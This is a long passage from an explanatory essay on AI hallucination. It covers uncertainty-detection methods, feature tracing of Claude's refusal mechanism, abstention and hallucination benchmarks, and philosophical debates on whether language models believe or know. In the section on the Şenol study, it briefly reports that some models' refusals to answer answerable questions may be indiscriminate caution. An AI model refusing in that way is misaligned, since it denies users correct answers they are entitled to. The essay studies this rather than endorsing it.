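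Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, mostly about general knowledge and the life sciences, with one set of maths problems. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the wording, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the network's internal activity. The classifier also got worse when the new questions came from a different set than its training questions, a problem semantic entropy doesn't have because it requires no training.

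The method can also group answers too finely. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply as unreliable. More importantly, it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten runs, giving an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

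Semantic entropy comes close to measuring what philosophers call safety, meaning that a belief could not easily have been false. When entropy is high, even a correct answer is partly luck. Low entropy shows only that the answer is stable, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

Farquhar and colleagues take their results to suggest that models are better at knowing what they don't know than Kadavath and colleagues had argued, and add that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". An outside program computes the spread of answers over ten runs. A user normally gets one run, and its wording may not show whether the other nine would have differed.

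### When a name is familiar

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does affect the answer within a single run. They broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and followed how these features strengthen or weaken one another. One group of features pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer, and this group is active by default when a user asks a question. Another group responds to familiar names and suppresses the refusal.

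When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names suppress its default refusal and it answers basketball. When it is asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, nothing suppresses the refusal, so it declines to answer. The researchers then switched on the features for known names artificially while asking about Batkin, and Claude answered that he plays chess. This shows that the features help to cause Claude to answer or decline.

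A model that recognises a person's name can usually answer questions about them, because its training included a lot of text about them. But that text may not cover a particular question, and the model may then answer wrongly because the name is familiar. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, one model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal, although it had no correct title to offer.

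This might also explain some of the invented references that fit the singleton theory badly. A request for articles by a prominent scholar contains a familiar name, but the network may store the exact titles poorly. This explanation is speculative, and the Anthropic researchers studied only a handful of prompts in one model, which has since had many successors.

### The search for a truth signal

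Researchers would like to find a pattern of activity that marks statements as true, and familiarity is only a substitute for it. Their usual tool is a probe. To build one, they feed the model many statements labelled true or false, record the network's activity for each as a list of numbers, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the numbers. If the formula also works on new statements, the activity carries information about truth, or about something that usually accompanies it.

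The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this last possibility in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Most of the true statements in such a collection are also things that people often say, so a probe could succeed by detecting how common a statement is. When they tried existing probes on negated statements, the probes failed to generalise, which a probe that tracked truth should be able to do. A probe that tracked the association between Paris and France would probably misclassify "Paris is not the capital of France".

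Another method does without labels. It looks for a pattern that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since exactly one of the two is true. But many other properties behave in the same way. If most people believe a statement, they presumably disbelieve its negation, so the method might find popular opinion and never find truth. (Whether even a genuine truth signal would amount to a belief is a matter for the next section.)

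Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat the poor record of probes as evidence that the network often lacks the information. They also cite studies in which models make factual errors with high internal confidence. Those studies seem to me stronger evidence than the poor record of probes alone.

A probe can fail because it detects the wrong property, so a better probe might still work. Yona and colleagues concede that someone may build one, but they doubt that a single truth signal covers every obscure fact.

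### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 60%, and 60% of its answers are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. Deciding that requires discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues argue that researchers have overemphasized calibration and that weak discrimination is the real obstacle.

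In the studies they review, AUROC for realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. This share falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95, which no method they know of achieves on knowledge-heavy questions.

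They call this loss a utility tax and suggest that developers are often unwilling to accept it. They also conjecture that models may never be able to separate truths from errors perfectly. The simulation doesn't establish this, because it only shows how much utility is lost through abstention at a given level of discrimination, and that level could improve.

### Behaviour at the edge of knowledge

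Another approach is to look at what models do when they should decline to answer, rather than at their internal signals. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put 3,000 questions to 14 models in August 2026, with web search and extended reasoning switched off. A quarter of the questions were about invented people, places or works, and another quarter were about events after the model's training data ended. The rest asked for obscure but true facts, or for a value that the researchers had blacked out in a supplied document.

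Their overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines three quantities:

score = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of false claims + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of responses that decline to answer or hedge. Avoidance of false claims is the share of responses that are not unhedged wrong answers. Calibration compares stated confidence with accuracy on unhedged answers only. The scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

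Poor reading does not explain the low scores. On questions with the blacked-out values restored, the models found them 99.2% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 of these questions right but still came twelfth of 14 on the main test, with a score of 0.41.

Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint score, 0.86, and a calibration score of 0.58. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-best calibration score, 0.63, despite a restraint score of only 0.28. The correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, but with only 14 models, the true value could be zero or fairly large.

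Performance on invented names also poorly predicted performance on blacked-out documents. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on the names and eleventh on the documents, while Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on the names and first on the documents. This would make sense if models decline to answer questions about invented names because the names are unfamiliar, since unfamiliarity wouldn't help them notice a gap in a document.

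Leaving calibration aside, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a correct unhedged answer earns only 0.45, because the unhedged answer counts as a lack of restraint. This does not matter for invented names, which have no correct answer, but the models answered almost a quarter of the obscure questions correctly without hedging and lost points for it. Only the questions about documents had a matched set of answerable questions, so some of the restraint may be indiscriminate caution.

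The program that sorted the responses was fairly unreliable. Şenol and colleagues had two people label a sample of 560 responses. Compared with their labels, the program understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, and its errors differed between model families. The same four Claude models took the top four places under the human labels, so the broad ordering is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

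### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, maintains a benchmark for questions of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. It yields three figures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

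net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, with unpublished values calculated from the published ones. The 2025 models were tested on the original version of the test, and the 2026 models on a revised version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

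| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were about equally accurate, but they handled the questions they couldn't answer differently. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026. Its hallucination rate was higher than Grok 4's, although it gave far fewer wrong answers.

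Accuracy and hallucination rate can therefore rise together. Imagine a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of the 60 questions it didn't get right, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 20 out of 40, or 50%, even though it makes no new errors. The more familiar cause is guessing, which adds both correct and wrong answers.

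A low rate can be equally misleading. In a September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon leads on net score, at 54. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%. Since Argon is not among the top three on net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

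The improvement since 2025 is still large. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Carbon's 54 on a harder set of questions is some evidence against the pessimism of Yona and colleagues. Nobody has published how many questions Carbon would get right if it had to answer them all. If the number is about 68 in 100, the best accuracy of any model on the list, then Carbon withholds roughly one correct answer in seven to keep its errors at 5 in 100. That share is much smaller than 28%, and achieving it would require better discrimination than Yona and colleagues found in the studies they reviewed. If Carbon could get many more than 68 right, it withholds a larger share and the comparison with 28% no longer holds.

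The incentives may also be changing. The company's general ranking of models has included this benchmark, which penalizes errors, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Abstaining can therefore improve a model's position on at least one prominent leaderboard.

Other tests give much higher rates. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* covers HalluHard, a set of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of AA-Omniscience, which have a different denominator. Long answers also contain more claims that can be wrong.

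### From the signal to the answer

A signal in the network doesn't help a reader unless it changes what the model writes. Two Gemini models show how much this can matter. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between the two models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That comes to about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer correct answer per 100 questions.

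If the newer model had started declining questions at random, it would have lost many more correct answers. It must have had some way to tell what it knew from what it was guessing, and the older model may well have had much of the same information without acting on it. But the newer model may also have learned new facts that made up for the correct answers it withheld. The improvement also did not extend to every task, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor in The Decoder's fact-checking test.

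Asking a model how confident it is does not straightforwardly reveal whether it knows the answer, because the number it gives is also generated text. Şenol and colleagues instructed their models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they did not answer a question. The models followed this instruction in 7% to 80% of their refusals, depending on the model. Most models often wrote 1 instead, apparently as a flag, and some gave values such as 0.95, which may have expressed confidence in the decision to decline.

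Yona and colleagues want developers to train models to express the uncertainty they have. A model should sound sure if it would give the same answer again, and hedge if it would probably give a conflicting one. Take a group of answers with a confidence of 60%, of which 60% are in fact correct. A model that may only answer or abstain has to discard all of them or assert all of them. One that can hedge keeps the correct ones and presents the others as possibilities. This goal is easier to reach than truth because it requires the wording to match only the model's own state. It also leaves every confident error in place, and part of the promised reduction in hallucinations comes from no longer counting a hedged error as one. (How readers respond to hedges is a separate question.)

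It is hard to train a model to distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing. Developers need examples that express doubt only where the model lacks knowledge, but what a particular model knows changes as training continues. Training it to answer "I don't know" about a fact it has already learned trains it to misreport its own knowledge.

A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. On a test full of rare names, this would look just like self-knowledge. Yona and colleagues therefore call for causal tests, which check whether the hedging depends on the model's internal state. Anthropic's Michael Batkin experiment was such a test. The researchers changed the internal signal but not the question, and the model stopped refusing.

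## Can a language model believe or know anything?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". She then asks for the birthday of a retired surveyor whose name appears a few times in the training data, but never with a date of birth. The model answers "3 March", which happens to be right, although the chance of that was about 1 in 365. Both answers are true, and nothing in their wording distinguishes them. But if the model knows either answer, it is surely the capital.

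The traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief ought to explain the difference between the two answers. Its truth condition can't, because both answers are true. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) object in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that models do not evaluate truth, but their definition of knowledge requires only that the proposition be true, and Canberra is the capital of Australia whether or not a model evaluates that claim. The difference must lie in belief, justification, or something the definition leaves out.

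### What a belief would require

Krzanowski and Lipińska also deny that models have beliefs. They define belief as a mental state that only humans and some animals have, and add that machines have no mental states. Their argument assumes an answer to the question at issue. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) instead ask what the leading theories of belief require, then look in the network for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act.

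Much of their evidence on representation comes from a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. Probes trained on its internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. On its own, this might show only that the activity records the moves and the probe computes the board from them. Researchers therefore edit the activity so that the probe classifies a square as a different colour, and check whether the model's output changes to match. If it does, the model must be using the information.

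So the states should carry information about the world and help to cause what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss three more conditions. First, the states should support familiar kinds of reasoning. Second, relations among them should mirror relations in the world, as the similarities among a model's states for colours mirror those among the colours themselves. Third, the states should have gained their role through selection. Toads, for example, respond to small, dark, moving things because that response helped earlier toads catch flies. In a network, training is the selection process, since it keeps the settings that reduce prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can meet all five conditions.

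The answer about Canberra plausibly meets them too. The network has a state that links Australia to its capital, and changing that state would change the answer. It has no such state for the surveyor's birthday. Before the program draws a date, the network spreads its probability over the calendar and gives 3 March no more than 4 March. Once the program draws "3 March", the date is part of the text that the network reads, and if the user asks for the surveyor's star sign, the model will probably say Pisces. Perhaps the model has then acquired a belief from its own guess. It may equally be keeping its answers consistent, as a novelist does with a character's age. In either case, the model guessed the date before it had anything that could count as a belief about it.

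A misconception that the model repeats in every run is different, because the network then has a stable state that is wrong. A theory of belief has to allow for false states, which some definitions of information make difficult. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given that state, so a state can't carry false information. He allowed for error by letting a state's content depend on the information it carried at the end of a learning period. Looser definitions require only that the state make p more probable.

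Representing something is also not enough for believing it, since a person can picture their kitchen flooded without believing that it is. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation of them includes goals and a view of the world. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive, and leave the question open.

Dispositional theories of belief require less. On these theories, to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to be disposed to act and reason as if it were, for example by saying so when asked, correcting someone who says Sydney, and sending a visitor who wants to see the federal parliament to Canberra. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised on learning otherwise, which a model may well lack. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions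 whether belief requires these experiential dispositions, and argues that if it doesn't, "language agents" can have beliefs and desires. Language agents are programs built around a language model that keep written records of their plans and observations. Their designers intend these records to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology.

### Taking the whole system at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the strongest claim in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" whose use of language reflects what it knows, believes and wants (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from what any user can observe, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and build an account of the whole system from there, without first settling on a theory of belief. *Deflating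 Deflationism* (2025) notes that their broad defence is unusual, because most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time, and that the defence takes no position on consciousness.

As part of their case, Cappelen and Dever attack two common arguments. One starts from the premise that a model is autocomplete and concludes that it is just autocomplete. They compare this to saying that a van Gogh is just plant pigment suspended in oil. The premise is true, but it takes a further argument to show that the model is nothing more than autocomplete.

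The other argument is that a model's bad performance is evidence that it has no mind. But children also make things up and say things they have no evidence for, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who notice that people can't remember what happened 742 days ago and wrongly infer that people have no minds.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks hallucination proves that a model has no beliefs at all, but it does not show that there is a belief behind every sentence a model produces. Errors are quite good evidence about what a mind believes, even though they are poor evidence about whether there is a mind. For example, a child who gives a different birthday for her teacher each time someone asks has plenty of beliefs, but none about the date.

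### Training, the octopus and shifting answers

A common objection is that models do not aim at truth, because pretraining rewards them only for predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can help a model predict text. A network that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook will do better if it has some grasp of physics.

Training selects for truth only where text follows the facts. People who write about Australia's capital mostly write "Canberra", so a network that has the fact right also predicts well. On some other subjects, a false claim is more common than the true one. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint, cites evidence that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print considerably more often than the correction. For some facts, such as the surveyor's birthday, there is no text to learn from.

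Another objection is that a system trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who send messages along it. When one of them describes a catapult she has invented, Bender and Koller argue, the octopus can't understand her because it has never seen anything on the islands. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on the octopus, but they doubt the general principle. Cats cause people to write about them, and that writing shapes the network, so a long causal chain links cats to the network. Representation also doesn't always need a direct causal link. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, although it neither causes the storm nor results from it. The objection also applies equally to both answers, since the model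 has seen neither Canberra nor the surveyor.

A more troubling objection to the claim that models have beliefs is that their answers can change with the wording. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) mentions that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Someone who believed that Berlin was the capital would complete both sentences with Berlin. People's answers also vary with the framing of a question, though rarely about such a simple fact. The natural conclusion is that belief comes in degrees and that such a model has less of it. The objection does not apply to the Canberra answer if the model gives that answer however the question is worded.

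Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so further experiments on networks may not resolve them. But on the theories that allow a network to have beliefs, the Canberra answer is a good candidate for a belief and the birthday answer is not.

### Reading beliefs off the network

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers proposes looking for beliefs more directly. *Language Without Propositions* describes his proposal, from a 2025 draft, and argues against it. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are stances towards a proposition. Researchers can already find features that respond to single concepts, but features for Canberra and for capitals don't show whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital, doubts it or wishes it were not so. Chalmers wants methods that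 recover the whole proposition together with the model's attitude to it. He does not think that a system must be conscious to have attitudes in this sense.

Chalmers draws the theory behind the method from radical interpretation. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who must work out what speakers of an unknown language mean and what they believe at the same time, using each to infer the other. In David Lewis's version, which Chalmers follows, the interpreter may also use facts about the speaker's internal physical makeup. For a language model, these would include facts about the network's middle layers, which appear to store associations such as that between a country and its capital.

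*Language Without Propositions* bases its objection on Davidson's own principle of charity. Under this principle, an interpreter has to assume that most of what a speaker says is true and coherent, because the interpreter can recognise a mistake only against a background of agreement. If someone seems to say that cats are made of glass and fly south in winter, the interpreter has most likely mistranslated "cat". The preprint argues that hallucination is so widespread that this assumption fails for language models, and so nobody can interpret them as rational agents. Chalmers had already replied that people give many wrong answers too, and that models answer correctly every time on many subjects.

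Chalmers has the stronger argument. The background Davidson describes consists of ordinary truths, such as that cats are animals and that Canberra is in Australia, and models get a very large number of these right. The preprint gives no count showing that they don't. Even on the deliberately hard questions of AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model answered about two-thirds correctly.

The rest of the argument has problems too. The preprint states that post-training creates the middle layers' contents, but pretraining in fact fits every layer. It also concedes that current networks represent simple propositions after all, though each is spread over many vectors instead of the preferred single vector. But human brains presumably spread out their contents as well. The preprint's warning against inferring true beliefs from good prediction is more convincing.

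### Reasons and reliability

If a model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital, an internalist will decide whether the belief is justified by looking for reasons that the model can reach by reflection. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that knowledge requires a person to understand why a proposition counts as true or, failing that, to check consistently whether the source is reliable. In Hila's view, models do neither, but they pass on information that people have already justified, and do so fairly reliably. Hila counts this reliability as a kind of justification, but not the kind that produces knowledge.

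The standard is demanding. A seven-year-old who learned at school that Canberra is the capital has not checked her teacher's record, and most people would still say that she knows it. Hila partly allows for this by treating justification as something that a community shares, so that a pupil can rely on a teacher who relies on an atlas. But a model trained on the atlas also stands in that chain, and it is not obvious why the pupil should get more credit for her place in it. One possible reason is that she can learn to check her sources, and has a duty to do so as she grows up. (A model can of course produce reasons when someone asks for them. Whether those reasons support its answer is a question for a later section.)

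Reliabilists hold that a model doesn't need reasons to know something, as long as the process behind its answer tends to produce true beliefs. Krzanowski and Lipińska reject the idea that models know things, but they admit that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in animals and machines, and they leave that theory outside the scope of their paper.

Šekrst, in *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, considers the same approach. For the sake of argument, she treats a model's predictions as beliefs and its training, including the training data, as their justification. A hallucination is then a prediction that the training data does not justify. She raises the objection that nobody can be certain the whole process is reliable, since it is largely hidden. High confidence doesn't show that it is reliable, because the program also chose the hallucinated words for their high probability.

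### How reliable is the process?

The difficulty for reliabilism is to say which process produced an answer. The same network gave both answers by the same loop. Imagine that it also answers another 998 questions, so that 635 of the thousand are about well-documented facts such as capitals, and 365 are about birthdays missing from the training data. With invented but realistic figures, its record depends on the description:

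| Description of the process | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 1,000 | 63% |
| Answering a question about a well-documented fact | 635 | 99% |
| Answering a question about an undocumented birthday | 365 | 0.3% |
| Giving this answer about the surveyor on this occasion | 1 | 100% |

All four descriptions of the process are accurate. Under the broadest description, the answers about the capital and the birthday come from the same mediocre process, so the model knows both or neither. Under the narrowest, even a lucky guess comes from a process that has never failed. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem, and it arises for people too. When someone recognises a friend across the street at dusk, the process could be described as seeing, seeing in poor light, or recognising this friend at this distance.

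Researchers studying a network have some hope of finding a description that does not depend on the result they want. Fierro and colleagues point to work that tries to separate a mechanism for recalling facts from one for guessing. If the two differ, the descriptions should follow the mechanisms, and the Canberra answer belongs with other cases of recall. But in the Anthropic study of Claude, a familiar name could trigger an answer even when the network had no fact to recall, and it is unclear whether that counts as faulty recall or guessing.

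The problem is less pressing when a model abstains. If the model declined all 365 questions about undocumented birthdays, it would get 99% of its answers right under the broad description too, and the choice between descriptions would hardly matter. If it guesses freely, anyone who wants to credit it with knowledge has to specify which of its answers they mean.

### Two kinds of luck

Guessing the birthday correctly is a simple case of epistemic luck. The model had no evidence for its answer, so the answer was unjustified and clearly doesn't count as knowledge under the traditional definition.

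A man who reads the right time from a stopped clock is a harder case, because his belief is justified but true only by luck. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963.

A model could be in the same position. Suppose a country plans to move its capital from an old port to a new inland city. A reputable news agency mistakenly announces the move a year early, other outlets copy the story, and a model trained on those stories learns to name the inland city as the capital. By the time a user asks the model for the capital, the move has taken place. The model's answer is true, it is the same every time, and it comes from sources that are nearly always right. But it is true only because the move happened after the false report. Šekrst mentions Gettier in connection with hallucination but doubts that his problem arises for models in its usual form, since they may not have beliefs in the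 ordinary sense. If they do, this looks like a genuine Gettier case.

The logic of justification that Šekrst applies to models shows where such cases get in. In this logic, t:F means that t is a justification for F. For a mathematical proof one can add the axiom

t:F → F

which states that whatever has a justification is true. Šekrst warns against the axiom for ordinary evidence, because a post on social media would then be enough to make a claim true. Without it, F can be false although t supports it. And if F can be false, it can also turn out true for reasons unconnected with t, as the news agency's story did.

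The safety condition requires that a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false, which should rule out both kinds of luck. The birthday answer was not safe, because sampling again would almost certainly have produced a different date. The answer about the inland city was not safe either, because it would have been false if the move had been delayed by a few months.

Whether an answer about the capital of Australia could easily have been false depends on the model. The network imagined at the start of this reference gave "Sydney" a probability of 7%, so it would be wrong about one time in fourteen, and its answer could easily have been false. A better network might output "Canberra" in 9,999 draws out of 10,000. The test should also vary the wording, since the user could easily have phrased the question differently. The model that completes one sentence about Germany with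 Berlin and another with Hamburg fails this part of the test, even if it completes each sentence consistently.

Safety has to cover similar questions as well as repetitions of the same one. Suppose developers remove the randomness, so that the program always takes the most likely token, and "3 March" is slightly more likely than any other date. The model will then give the surveyor's birthday correctly every time. But this is no more knowledge than before, because the model would produce the birthdays of the surveyor's neighbours in the same way and get almost all of them wrong. How similar the questions must be is again the generality problem, because "formed in the same way" needs a description of the way.

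### Five definitions and how to test them

Fierro and colleagues take five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and work out how one could test a language model against each.

| Knowledge is ... | What a test would have to establish |
|---|---|
| true belief that fits the rest of one's beliefs | The model is confident of the statement and of whatever follows from it, and of nothing that contradicts it |
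| justified true belief | The model is confident of the statement, and a training text clearly states it or sound reasoning leads to it |
| a basic state that does not consist of belief plus something else | The network keeps known facts in a store of their own |
| true belief that results from intellectual virtue | The model gives the answer because it aims at truth, for instance by relying on a source that it can tell is reliable |
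| belief that leads to correct predictions | The model is probably right about the statement and about those consequences that matter for the task |

Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives. A model can assign a high probability to "He was born on 3 March" without assigning it a higher probability than the same sentence with another date. The surveyor's birthday therefore doesn't count as knowledge under four of the five definitions. The fifth treats knowledge as basic, and in its crudest version a model knows whatever it outputs, so both the lucky date and a wrong date would count as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues advise against using this version, and they know of no one who has found a separate store of known facts in an ordinary network.

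They try some of the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answers that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the first definition the model does not know that they are. It passes the test for justified true belief, because it can explain step by step why platypuses are mammals. It also passes the test based on correct predictions, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

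The failure under the first definition is less clear than it looks. People who know that platypuses lay eggs still say, as a generalization, that mammals don't, just as they say that birds fly. The definition also requires a believer to accept everything that follows logically from a belief, which no human does.

Their version of justification has the opposite fault, because it requires only that the model's belief or inference be partly interpretable. If researchers trace an answer to a page of conspiracy theories, they have explained where it came from without justifying it. The news agency's premature story about the capital would also count as justification, because the training data contains a text that clearly states the fact.

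The definition by virtue comes from Linda Zagzebski, who designed it to deal with Gettier cases. In one of her examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but condemns the wrong man because someone has forged the evidence. Somebody then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the right man serves the sentence, but not because of the judge's good work. The model that named the inland city is in a similar position. However, this definition is the hardest to apply to networks. Fierro and colleagues require that truthfulness alone motivate the belief, and it is hard to say what would count as a motive in a system that developers have trained to predict text and then to please its raters.

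Fierro and colleagues' attributions of the definitions to particular philosophers also need some caution. They credit justified true belief to Robert Nozick, who is better known for the view that a knower's belief must track the truth, so that she would not hold it if it were false. They describe Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as basic, as a relativist about truth, though philosophers do not usually read him that way.

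### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The virtue definition of knowledge was the most popular among the philosophers, 62% of whom agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. Just as many computer scientists agreed with justified true belief, while 47% of the philosophers accepted it and 34% did not. Roughly half of the computer scientists accepted plain true belief as knowledge, but roughly half of the philosophers rejected it.

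On language models themselves, they answered as follows. The remaining respondents were undecided.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The groups were so small that one computer scientist accounts for nearly three percentage points, and the survey asked about the models of 2024. Its description of true belief also left out the requirement that beliefs fit together, which may have reduced support for that definition. The philosophers' doubts do not seem to rest on a general view that only people can know things, since just 22% of them denied that non-human entities can, but that question covered animals as well as machines.

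### Knowing the capital and guessing the birthday

A person can know one thing and guess another. A geography teacher at a pub quiz may know every capital but have no idea when a minor actor was born. For a reliabilist, the same can be true of a network, as long as different processes produce its answers. One can check this by asking for Australia's capital many times, in different wordings, then asking for other capitals and for things that follow from the answer. If all the answers are right, and editing the network's link between Australia and Canberra changes the related answers together, recall is a better description than guessing. The surveyor's birthday would fail this test because the network would give a different date when asked again.

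Unlike many models, the quiz player can usually tell when she is guessing. A second player might lack this ability and feel just as certain about the actor's birthday as about Canberra. An internalist may well say that this second player doesn't know the capital, because she can't distinguish it from her inventions by reflection. A reliabilist will say that she does know it, because her memory for capitals is reliable whether or not she can tell. Models fall between the two players, since their internal signals separate recall from guessing moderately well.

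Some facts fall between the capital and the birthday. Suppose a second surveyor's obituary appears once in the training data, and the model gives his date of birth correctly in 60 draws out of 100, with the other 40 answers scattered over the calendar. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so the model has clearly retained something from the obituary. But its answer is not safe, because it would have been wrong in 40 draws out of 100. A person with a memory this unreliable would hedge, for example by saying "I think it was in March".

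## Is hallucination a distinct kind of error?

Many people use "hallucination" for almost any false output from a chatbot, and most would have used it if the model had given the surveyor's birthday as 4 March. But false outputs come about in different ways, and it is not obvious that they are all the same kind of error.

### Three errors to compare

In 2023 a lawyer got into trouble for using ChatGPT to research a legal brief. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recounts that the cases ChatGPT supplied did not exist. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, complained of "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations".

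DeepSeek-V3 made a different kind of mistake when it counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has only one. The question included the word itself.

The other error began with a hoax. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them. She told Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the idea came from lectures in which she showed students where language models get their data. The team posted two blog posts, and two papers on a preprint server, a site that hosts research before other scientists have reviewed it. The lead author's name translates to "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. One paper thanked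 a professor at Starfleet Academy and credited its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name was also a clue that it was fake, since doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions.

Chatbots repeated it anyway. Microsoft Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light causes it, as the hoax papers did. Some people made the same mistake. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Nobody would call that paper's mistake a hallucination. It came from trusting a bad source, either directly or through something else that relied on it.

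### Seeing what is not there

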